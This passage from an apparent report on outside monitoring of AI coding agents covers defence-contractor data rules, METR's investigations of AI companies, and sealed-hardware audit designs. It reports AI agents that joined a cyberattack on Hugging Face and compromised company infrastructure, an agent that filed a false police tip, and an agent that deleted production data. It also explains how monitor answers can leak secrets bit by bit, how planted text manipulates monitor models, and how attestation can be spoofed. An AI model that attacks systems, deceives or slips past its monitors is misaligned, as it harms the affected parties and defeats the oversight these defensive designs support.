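A clearance alone doesn't entitle someone to read a file, because they must also need it for their work. An analyst with a Secret clearance who reviews alerts for one weapons programme shouldn't be able to read an agent's sessions from another programme. A monitor that pools every transcript in one searchable database would break this rule unless it kept each programme's transcripts separate. Watcher's option to require approval for each session could help, but the approver would also need the right access.

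The government must also authorise any computer system that handles classified information, and contractors can't connect such a system to the public internet. If an agent copied a classified paragraph into a session on an ordinary laptop, the hosted version of Watcher could pass it to Apollo, Amazon and two AI companies within seconds. The contractor would have to report the leak and help find and remove every copy.

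### Export controls on what foreign nationals see

US export controls cover information as well as goods. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover technical data about military items, including related software. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology with possible military uses. Under both, showing controlled source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent US resident or refugee.

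J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let graduate students from China and Iran work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. A foreign engineer at a monitoring provider could similarly receive controlled data by opening a transcript to diagnose a fault.

Sending unencrypted controlled data to a server abroad is also an export, whether or not anyone reads it. If the server is in the United States, whether there is an export depends mainly on who sees the data. The State Department explained in 2016 that technical data is released when a foreign person actually views it, not when they could theoretically reach it. This differs from the capability test that some California judges apply to wiretapping claims.

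Encryption helps more here than under health privacy law. Neither set of regulations treats sending or storing unclassified data as an export if strong encryption protects it all the way from sender to recipient, nobody in between has the key, and the data stays out of certain countries. A customer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its transcripts in London. But a monitor has to read a transcript to score it, so the exemption ends when the provider decrypts the transcript.

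Under ITAR, a company needs authorisation to give a foreign person a password or decryption key that would let them open controlled technical data. A transcript in which the agent printed such a password could therefore raise an export issue, even if the agent never opened the controlled files.

White Circle's terms make the customer responsible for export compliance, including any required licence. Apollo's terms don't mention export controls, but the exporter is responsible under US law anyway.

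### Cloud authorisation and the defence contractor rules

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government requires contractors to protect even though it isn't classified, such as some engineering drawings and the source code of many military systems. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires defence contractors to protect it. If they put it in an outside company's cloud, the service must meet the Moderate standard of FedRAMP, the government's security authorisation programme for cloud services, or an equivalent standard.

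Encrypting the data doesn't remove this requirement, according to an FAQ on the rules from Echelon Cyber, a security consultancy. The Department of Defense's *Technical Application of CMMC Requirements* (2025) explains that no official list of equivalent services exists, so the contractor has to check the evidence for any service that claims to be equivalent. The cloud company must also help with the government's investigation if there is a security incident.

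The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in 32 CFR Part 170, checks whether contractors follow these rules. Level 2, for companies that handle CUI, has 110 security requirements. CMMC also covers outside providers that handle certain data. eCFR's *§ 170.4 Acronyms and definitions* treats a company that manages security for a contractor as an external service provider if its systems handle CUI or "security protection data". Security protection data includes passwords to the protected systems and log files that security tools collect.

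A tool that blocks dangerous commands on a contractor's protected machines probably counts as a security tool, and its records as security protection data. If the provider handles only this kind of data, the contractor includes the service in its own assessment, and the provider doesn't need FedRAMP authorisation or a separate assessment. If the provider also handles CUI, a cloud service must meet the FedRAMP standard, while any other service becomes part of the contractor's assessment under eCFR § 170.19.

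This distinction works well for a traditional security company that collects sign-in times and network addresses, but it is much less useful for agent monitoring because an agent's log often contains the code itself. A provider can't avoid the stricter rule by calling the transcript "log data", because that rule applies to CUI "with or without" security data. The provider could stay under the lighter rule by receiving only metadata and counts of system activity, but detectors that use such data catch fewer attacks in text.

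CUI is hard to filter out of transcripts because contractors can't always recognise it. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports complaints that officials mark CUI inconsistently. A filter that looks for official labels would therefore miss some of it, and may also miss lines that an agent copies without the label.

On 13 July, the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced that it was suspending part of CMMC but keeping the self-assessments. The suspended part would have required many contractors, from 10 November 2026, to have an outside assessor confirm that they met the 110 requirements. Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, reports that this requirement would have affected roughly 80,000 companies and that the department suspended it because of the cost to smaller firms. By September the department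 had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half of respondents supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps.

The pause changes who checks a contractor's security, but the Department of War stressed that contractors must still follow the DFARS clause on protecting the data. A senior official at each company must also confirm every year that it complies, and a false statement can lead to a claim for three times the government's loss. In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. Among other failings, it had used an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met the FedRAMP Moderate standard or its equivalent. A contractor that sent CUI to an unauthorised monitor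 would make much the same mistake.

### A US defence contractor and a British provider

Suppose a contractor in Virginia writes control software for military drones and wants Apollo, which has servers in London and uses American AI suppliers, to monitor its coding agents. The contractor's options depend on what each agent is working on.

The contractor's own billing system is the easiest case. Its code is a trade secret at most, and payment records are usually too routine to fall under the government's rules. The contractor could use hosted Watcher with suitable confidentiality terms. The contractor should run these agents on different machines from those it uses for defence work, because a tool that protects machines holding CUI would become part of the CMMC assessment.

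An agent that works on CUI needs a different arrangement. Apollo sells hosted Watcher as software that customers use online, so it appears to be a cloud service under the Pentagon's guidance. It would then need FedRAMP Moderate authorisation or an equivalent, which Apollo doesn't promise in its terms. The contractor could host Watcher itself, and if no data reached Apollo, Apollo would be only a software supplier. But the excerpts that Watcher sends for scoring would still contain CUI, so the OpenAI and Anthropic services that receive them would need to meet the same standard. An AI company may have authorisation for its government service but not for its ordinary one. The contractor must also check whether the Pentagon currently lets its suppliers use each company's models.

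The drone's control code is probably export-controlled as well as CUI. Uploading it to London would be an export, so the contractor would need a licence, a government-approved agreement or an exemption. Since September 2024, ITAR has had an exemption for transfers between the United States, the UK and Australia, but it excludes a list of sensitive technologies and would apply only if Apollo had enrolled as an authorised user. Civilian technology is easier to export to the UK, because the Commerce Department dropped most of its remaining licence requirements for the country in 2024. Even then, showing the code to an engineer in London who is a citizen of a third country might require separate permission.

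Self-hosting avoids the export to London, but the AI companies may employ foreign nationals in the United States or process requests abroad. The contractor would need a service that keeps the data in the country and allows only US persons to access it, which some government cloud regions offer. It would also have to be careful when asking Apollo for help, because an engineer in London watching a shared screen while the contractor reproduced a fault could see controlled code.

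The contractor can't use hosted Watcher for classified code. Apollo is an English company, so it can't hold a US facility clearance, though a US subsidiary might obtain one with a sponsor and a plan to limit British control. Otherwise, Apollo could supply only the software. The contractor would install it on an authorised network after a security review and connect it to a model already on that network. The contractor's own cleared staff would maintain the software and read the alerts.

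| Code the agent works on | If Apollo hosts Watcher | If the contractor hosts Watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company code | Allowed with suitable confidentiality terms | Allowed, though AI companies still receive excerpts |
| CUI | Apollo's service and the AI services must meet FedRAMP Moderate or an equivalent | The AI services, and any outside cloud host, must meet the same standard |
| Export-controlled code | The upload to London may also need a licence or an exemption | The AI services must also keep the data in the US and away from foreign nationals |
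| Classified code | Prohibited | Possible only on an authorised network, with a model on that network and cleared staff |

Self-hosting helps most in the middle two rows, because it removes Apollo from the list of companies that need approval. But it can make the monitor worse if the contractor has to replace Apollo's default models. The contractor should test any substitute first, on the same network as the code.

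### Who can monitor AI models on classified networks

AI models already run on classified networks. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a top-secret network with no internet connection. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them. A model developer can't monitor sessions remotely on a network like this, as it can for ordinary customers.

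In February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. It said that the models would run only in the cloud, where it would operate its own safety software, and that OpenAI employees with security clearances would remain involved. This would give OpenAI some ability to monitor its models on the classified network. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many employees could read sessions, which sessions they could read, or what would happen if they and the military disagreed about an alert.

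Government staff could also do the monitoring. Since 2011, federal agencies have had to run programmes to detect insiders who misuse classified networks, and cleared analysts already review what people do on them. These analysts could review agents' transcripts too, but they would need new skills, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions looks different from an employee who is stealing documents.

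There seems to be no public example of an independent provider monitoring AI agents on a US classified network. The rules allow it if the provider is cleared and needs access for its work. But an agency or a cleared contractor would have to sponsor the provider, and the sponsor would often be the organisation whose agents the provider would monitor. The sponsor could end the provider's access by ending the contract, and classification rules could prevent the provider from publicly explaining its findings.

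## Case reports of outside access to AI companies

Outsiders who examine an AI company's own systems also face limits on what they can publish, because the company usually decides which confidential details they may reveal. Most public reports of such examinations come from METR, the non-profit that tested monitors with and without an agent's reasoning. In these cases, the AI company is like a monitoring provider's customer, since its own agents did the work and the logs contain its secrets. All the companies agreed to give outsiders access, so the reports may make access look easier to arrange than it usually is.

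### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym when about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

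OpenAI asked METR to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and anything after 13 July, although agents compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure after that date.

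The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, so the investigators couldn't query it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

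For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it provided a much larger set, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also found that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was usually the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

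An outsider who sees only what a company selects could make the same kind of mistake and never discover it. A monitoring provider can run a similar check by picking random actions from a separate record, such as a database log, and looking for them in the transcripts it received.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The reading agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, this overlap would lower the investigation's grade, even though the human investigators were outsiders.

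### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic later in 2026 was longer and instead examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

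Readers can't check that estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

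Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing such figures would help its rivals and end any trade secret protection. But readers need them to judge whether METR's estimate is sound. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and safety work, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. A redaction usually leaves a visible gap in a report, but the public would not have known about the dropped check if METR had not disclosed it. Access agreements should therefore let outside reviewers publish the original list of questions and any later changes.

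METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. During the same assessment, it read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

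### Who controls what the public reads

Companies have withheld very different amounts under similar terms. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the redactions justified on balance. In early 2026, METR examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026). METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except what it noted in the public report.

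In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could likewise redact any non-public information. It allowed Wijk and colleagues to publicly quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the main model. The public report still runs to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and explains in detail what the agents did.

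The difference probably comes from the questions more than from the companies. Investigators can describe an agent's actions without revealing how the developer trains its models, but to justify an estimate of research progress they need figures that rivals would want. An account of the deletion in the billing session would be closer to the Hugging Face report, because the provider could explain what the agent did while leaving out the password, the code and the client's details.

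Details are sometimes withheld for security reasons. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test, from 21 July to 11 August, of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents, and to the monitors' instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. The test uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

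OpenAI's researchers and security staff received a 61-page report, and METR published its own account on 22 October, ten weeks after the test ended. A delay like this gives a company time to fix problems before attackers can read about them. But the public account describes the system as of 21 July, so readers can't use it to judge how well OpenAI's monitoring worked by October.

A company can also influence a report without redacting anything. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they risked discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. METR likewise acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

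METR takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, but it accepts free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, then received and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict of interest review the person's work.

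### Proposals for regular access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper by researchers from GovAI and other institutions, argues for making such examinations routine. It proposes giving evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat factories. The company can protect its records better on its own premises than if it sends them elsewhere, and evaluators can ask the people who built the system about surprising findings. The paper identifies METR's test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, published in March 2026, as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI company. That test involved one person for three weeks and covered only part of the monitoring.

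They recommend continuous assessments in which evaluators can see everything that employees doing similar work can see. If the company refuses a request for information, it should explain why. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information under a narrow rule, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, if nothing else worked, to a government body.

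Embedded evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to their work, and companies may worry that the evaluators will find something that leads to a lawsuit. The researchers suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated operations and limiting what they can take off site. A contract could also impose a cooling-off period, presumably to stop an evaluator from moving straight to a competitor. However, keeping evaluators out of parts of the company also prevents them from discovering problems there.

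Anthropic has adopted part of the proposal. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the power to require redactions. In the assessment METR published three weeks after the announcement, that power covered all non-public information, which is much broader than the rule the researchers recommend.

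Companies also need to decide how much access each outsider should have. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on this question, with support from Google. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its design, its training data and documents about its development.

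RUSI's access-risk matrix is more detailed. It sets six types of access, from querying a model to using the computing infrastructure behind it, against seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised credentials, such as passwords
- access that continues after it should have ended

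Each combination has an indicative severity rating, which a developer can use to choose precautions. The ratings came from workshops and expert feedback, so they are informed opinions rather than measured rates of harm. The report also sets out technical, procedural and contractual precautions for each risk, and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both.

The three levels describe access to a model and are much less useful for describing access to logs. Wijk and colleagues had less than black-box access to the main model in the Hugging Face incident because they couldn't query it, but they read the raw reasoning from more than a thousand of its sessions. A customer would need a different scale to describe a monitoring provider's access, perhaps running from metadata through commands to full transcripts.

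Some of the risks in RUSI's matrix also matter less for a monitoring provider. Apollo never handles the weights of the agent's model, so it can't leak them. But the last three risks apply to the billing session. Its transcript contains a working password, an alert could accidentally expose that password, and Apollo could keep a copy after the contract ends.

### Breaches through outside parties

METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, which METR (2026) described in August, attackers broke into a researcher's personal cloud server in March and stole a key to METR's account for using public AI models. They used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use AI models heavily, and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill.

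In May, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished evaluation data in a database. METR had accidentally included some sensitive model outputs in that database. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it to obtain data.

METR already had careful rules for confidential information. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), which METR published in February, describes six levels of confidentiality and the use of animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", for unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating such a model can see its outputs, and new staff practise answering awkward questions about their work. Despite these rules, a researcher kept a key on a personal server, and someone put sensitive outputs in the wrong database. A customer that only reads a provider's written policies could miss similar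 weaknesses. It should also ask where employees can copy transcripts and keys, and what would alert the provider to unusual use.

People who work for a supplier can also misuse legitimate access. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Bloomberg reported that month that a small group of unauthorised users had reached the model, partly by using the access one member had as a worker for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

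In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse visits to its website for software developers. OpenAI told customers that the data might include names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. The data did not include prompts, passwords, keys or payment details, because Mixpanel never had them. Criminals could still use a customer's name and email address to write a convincing fake message from OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, Mixpanel noticed the attack on 9 November but did not supply the affected data until 25 November, so OpenAI could not tell exactly whom to warn for 16 days. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel.

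If a monitoring provider took 16 days to report stolen transcripts, someone might already have used the passwords in them. Customers should therefore change any password that appears in a transcript rather than wait for news of a breach.

### The false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had taken this and other unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done little harm, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

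Blocking review could have stopped the tip if the monitor had recognised that the website was real and that nobody had asked the agent to contact the police. If a later review had found the tip within a day, Anthropic could have warned the police before anyone spent time on it. The two months include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and then to report it. A faster monitor can shorten only the first part, because someone still has to decide to call the police.

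METR staff were at Anthropic for part of those two months, but they were studying the speed of its research. Outsiders can be present at a company without any of them watching for a particular kind of incident.

### Comparison with commercial monitoring

METR's investigations and a product like Watcher involve much of the same work: an outsider reads confidential transcripts, relies on AI models to handle the volume, and must judge whether an agent understood what it was doing. The case reports are therefore good evidence about problems such as incomplete records and unreliable AI readers, but much weaker evidence about how often a commercial monitor would catch a dangerous action, because the Hugging Face investigators already knew that an incident had happened and roughly where to look.

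Investigators also read transcripts in much more depth than a continuous monitor can. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 each. Those transcripts were unusually long, and the total includes experiments, but few customers would spend even a tenth of that to monitor an ordinary coding session. A continuous monitor has to be far cheaper and faster, but it can stop an action that investigators could only explain weeks later.

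The confidentiality risks differ too. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, whereas hosted Watcher sends transcripts to Apollo every day until the contract ends. Self-hosted Watcher is closer to an embedded assessment because the full record stays with the customer. Sealed computing might eventually let a provider check logs without being able to read them.

METR examines companies partly to inform the public, so a redaction can defeat some of the purpose of an examination. A monitoring provider works mainly for its customer, which already owns the secrets and can receive a full account of any incident. The provider and customer are therefore less likely to argue over redactions, but the public may never learn that the monitor missed something. Prospective customers would then have little evidence about the product except the seller's own figures.

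## Prototypes that check logs without revealing them

Several designs try to let a monitoring provider learn whether an agent did something dangerous without seeing details it doesn't need for their own sake, such as database passwords or clients' email addresses. The simplest designs send the provider less data. Newer ones let software inside a sealed computer read the full logs and release only an answer.

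### Sending the provider less

The easiest measure is to remove secrets before a transcript leaves the developer's machine, using a program that replaces passwords, keys and email addresses with placeholders. The program may miss an unusual password, and it does not hide a pricing method in the code. How much these replacements weaken detection is still largely unknown.

A customer can also leave out a whole category of data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that never records the model's reasoning, partly because model developers may forbid customers to log it. An investigator using such a log could see the deletion in the billing session, but perhaps not the mistaken belief that led to it.

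Their system also lets the customer keep the full record and its keys. It encrypts each event's content separately and stores it apart from a short readable entry with the tool's name, the time and a hash, which is a fixed-length fingerprint of the content. Each batch of events has a key derived from a master secret, and each event has a key derived from its batch key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't work out the others. The auditor can also check the decrypted content against the hash, so the customer can't substitute a different version. However, if a court ordered the customer to hand over a batch key, that key would decrypt every event in the batch. Nobody can score an event while it is encrypted, so this design suits investigations after an alert much better than blocking review.

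Short retention limits what a thief or a court can obtain later, but the provider still reads everything when scoring it. Short retention also prevents anyone from reviewing old sessions. If an agent copied a few client records in each of 50 sessions, a provider that deleted each session immediately would have trouble noticing the pattern.

Alternatively, the customer can run a first monitor on its own systems and send the provider only the excerpts that monitor flags. This keeps most harmless sessions private, but the provider can't catch a dangerous session that the first monitor missed. If the first monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions and the provider catches 93% of those, together they catch about 84%.

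Random checks can partly make up for this. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that a verifier hold only signed hashes of the evidence and later demand a random subset of the originals for examination in a secure environment. If a company had falsified 100 of 10,000 records, a random 1% sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. A single falsified record would go undetected 99% of the time, so sampling works better against repeated cheating than against one disastrous deletion.

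### A sealed computer between the two parties

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read. It can also prove which program it is running, which is called attestation. When the program starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that outsiders can trace to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider then compares this fingerprint with that of the published code. If the program has been changed in any way, the two fingerprints will differ.

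*Auditor in a box* (2026), which presents a working demonstration, and a companion paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026), build on this technology. They start from model developers that watch customers' conversations for misuse. A developer could make the same software look for political opinions just by changing its instructions, and customers would have no way to tell. The proposed remedy is verifiably scoped monitoring, which could also work between a monitoring provider and its customer:

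1. Both parties sign a plan. It fixes which questions the provider may ask, the code and the open model that will answer them, and the form of the answers. Any change needs both signatures again.
2. The sealed computer generates a pair of keys and publishes one of them with its attestation. Anyone can encrypt data with the published key, but only the same program on the same chip can decrypt it.
3. Software encrypts each transcript with the published key as the session proceeds, so whoever stores the transcripts holds only unreadable text.
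4. The provider submits a question. The program rejects it if it falls outside the plan. Otherwise, the program decrypts the transcripts inside the sealed computer and the model answers.
5. A filter releases the agreed answer and nothing else. Because the filter can be ordinary code, it can restrict the output to yes or no, whatever the model writes.

For the billing session, the plan might allow the question "Did the agent delete production data without the user asking for it?" The provider would learn that the answer is yes, but would not see the code, the password or the client's details. In the demonstration, a user uploads some chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The program returns totals only for groups of at least three.

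The same method could allow a less strict form of zero data retention (ZDR). *Auditor in a box* explains that AI companies resist offering ZDR partly because they can then check only one request at a time. Under its alternative, "ZDR-lite", the company keeps the logs but encrypts them so that only the sealed computer can open them and search for patterns across many days. *Auditor in a box* acknowledges that the logs still exist and could leak. The customer also has to trust the company to delete the readable copy it had while answering the request. A court that obtained the stored logs could not read them, but it might order both parties to sign a new plan that releases more.

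If the model raises a false alarm, the party it flagged can appeal within a set time. The party can make a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error, and run the question again. It can also ask a second question, which might show that an apparent reference to a public figure is really the name of an internal product. Both kinds of appeal run on the sealed computer, so neither party sees more than the plan allows. A public record lists failed appeals and briefly describes successful ones, which would expose someone who kept editing the data until the alarm stopped.

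*Auditor in a box* argues that easy appeals would let the parties make the monitor more sensitive. This is plausible when review happens after the agent acts, but when review blocks the action, each false alarm also stops somebody's work until the appeal succeeds. The argument also depends on an innocent party always having evidence to clear itself, but a developer may not remember whether a vague request covered a deletion. Appeals also don't reveal incidents the monitor missed, because nobody appeals those.

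### How much the answers can leak

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A series of $n$ answers, each with $k$ possible values, carries at most $n \log_2 k$ bits in total. A random password of 16 printable characters contains about 105 bits, so the time needed to leak it depends on what the sealed computer releases.

| What the provider receives | Most it can reveal | Time needed to carry the password |
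|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer a week | 52 bits a year | About two years |
| The number of flagged sessions each day, from 0 to 10 | 3.5 bits a day | About a month |
| A list of up to 10 flagged sessions out of 10,000 each day | 111 bits a day | One day |
| A yes or no for each of 10,000 sessions a day | 10,000 bits a day | About 15 minutes |

These are worst cases, and an honest question about deletions would reveal almost nothing about a password. But a dishonest provider might get a disguised question past the scope check. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes the simplest attack, which is to ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then ask the same about the second bit, and so on.

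Rowstron's system lets an outsider question an AI auditor about private code. The auditor can answer only true, false, unsure or error, and the outsider has about 40 questions per session, which limits the leak to about $40 \times \log_2 4 = 80$ bits per session. One session cannot leak a full 256-bit key, but four could. A limit on each answer or session therefore gives little protection by itself. The limit has to cover everything the provider receives while the secret remains valid.

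Limiting the number of alerts only partly limits what leaks, because the choice of which sessions to flag also carries information. There are about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose ten sessions out of 10,000, so that choice can carry about 111 bits. The customer already owns its secrets, so the sealed computer could send the full alert to the customer's staff and only a daily count to the provider. If the customer also changed its passwords every two weeks, the daily counts could not reveal a whole password before that password expired.

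The time a computer takes to answer can leak information too. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes. That would be fine for a weekly audit, but a developer can't wait 20 minutes for each command. In blocking review, the decision could instead go only to the developer's machine, and the provider could receive its count at the end of the day.

### Objections to sealed monitoring

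Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware behind it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. By matching the repeated patterns, they recovered a key that Intel's attestations rely on from a fully updated machine. They could then make an unprotected program pass as a sealed one, and they passed NVIDIA's check by presenting another computer's attestation. Intel and AMD don't include physical attacks like this among the threats their products protect against, and Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the encryption in current processors.

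The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so if the customer or the provider hosts it, the other has to trust the host not to tamper with it. Chuang and colleagues point to checks that the machine is in a secure data centre. *Auditor in a box* suggests that two parties who both trust Amazon could use Amazon's servers, while rival governments would have to be far more careful. Relying on a cloud company is reasonable for most companies, but they then have to trust it instead of the provider. Software attacks also remain possible. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that researchers have not systematically studied what a language model's patterns of memory use might reveal to another program on the same machine.

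The model inside the sealed computer may also be too weak for the job. Both parties need to be able to inspect it, which favours open models. The large cloud services offer little alternative, since according to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, which sell access to AI models, offers sealed execution through its model interface. Rowstron's system can use either a small open model inside the sealed computer or a stronger remote one, but a remote model's supplier receives some of the data. A customer would have to test whether an open model catches as many dangerous actions as Apollo's default models.

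Speed is a smaller problem. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that sealing a well-configured system reduced its output by about 1–3%, while standard software lost 30–40%. They work for Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection holds. *When Agents Handle Secrets* reports a performance loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's older H100 chips.

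A commercial provider may not want the customer to inspect its monitor, because the instructions it gives a model for scoring danger are part of what it sells. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a possible solution: an AI model reads the private code inside a sealed computer, then publishes an assessment along with the code's fingerprint. The customer could then confirm that the program watching its agents is the one the model assessed. The customer would still depend on the model to notice any hidden way the code could leak data.

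Text in a transcript can manipulate the model that reads it, and an attacker can practise on a private copy of an open model until an attack works. *Auditor in a box* proposes choosing at random between several models, so an attack has to work on all of them to be reliable. Each party could also put its own secret filter in front of the model. Rowstron relies more on deterrence. The company under audit must sign a record that covers every file the auditor read, so a planted instruction leaves signed evidence. That may deter the company, but it wouldn't deter a stranger who puts a malicious instruction on a web page that a coding agent reads, because the stranger doesn't sign the record.

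Finally, a person has to read the transcript to understand some incidents. A "yes" about the billing session wouldn't show which database the agent deleted or whether a backup survived. *Auditor in a box* acknowledges that even a capable model can fail because the sealed computer lacks some context. The customer's staff can read their own transcripts, but a customer that pays for the provider's analysts would want them to read the flagged session too. The plan could permit this, but the output limit would then no longer protect that session.

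### What works today

The *Auditor in a box* demonstration runs example plans in a real trusted execution environment, and outsiders can check its program against the published code. It isn't ready for confidential data because anyone can sign in as both parties and see what each has submitted, a restart may erase the data, and no determined opponent has tried to break it. ZDR-lite and weekly one-bit audits are proposed uses of the system, which has not been tried at an AI company.

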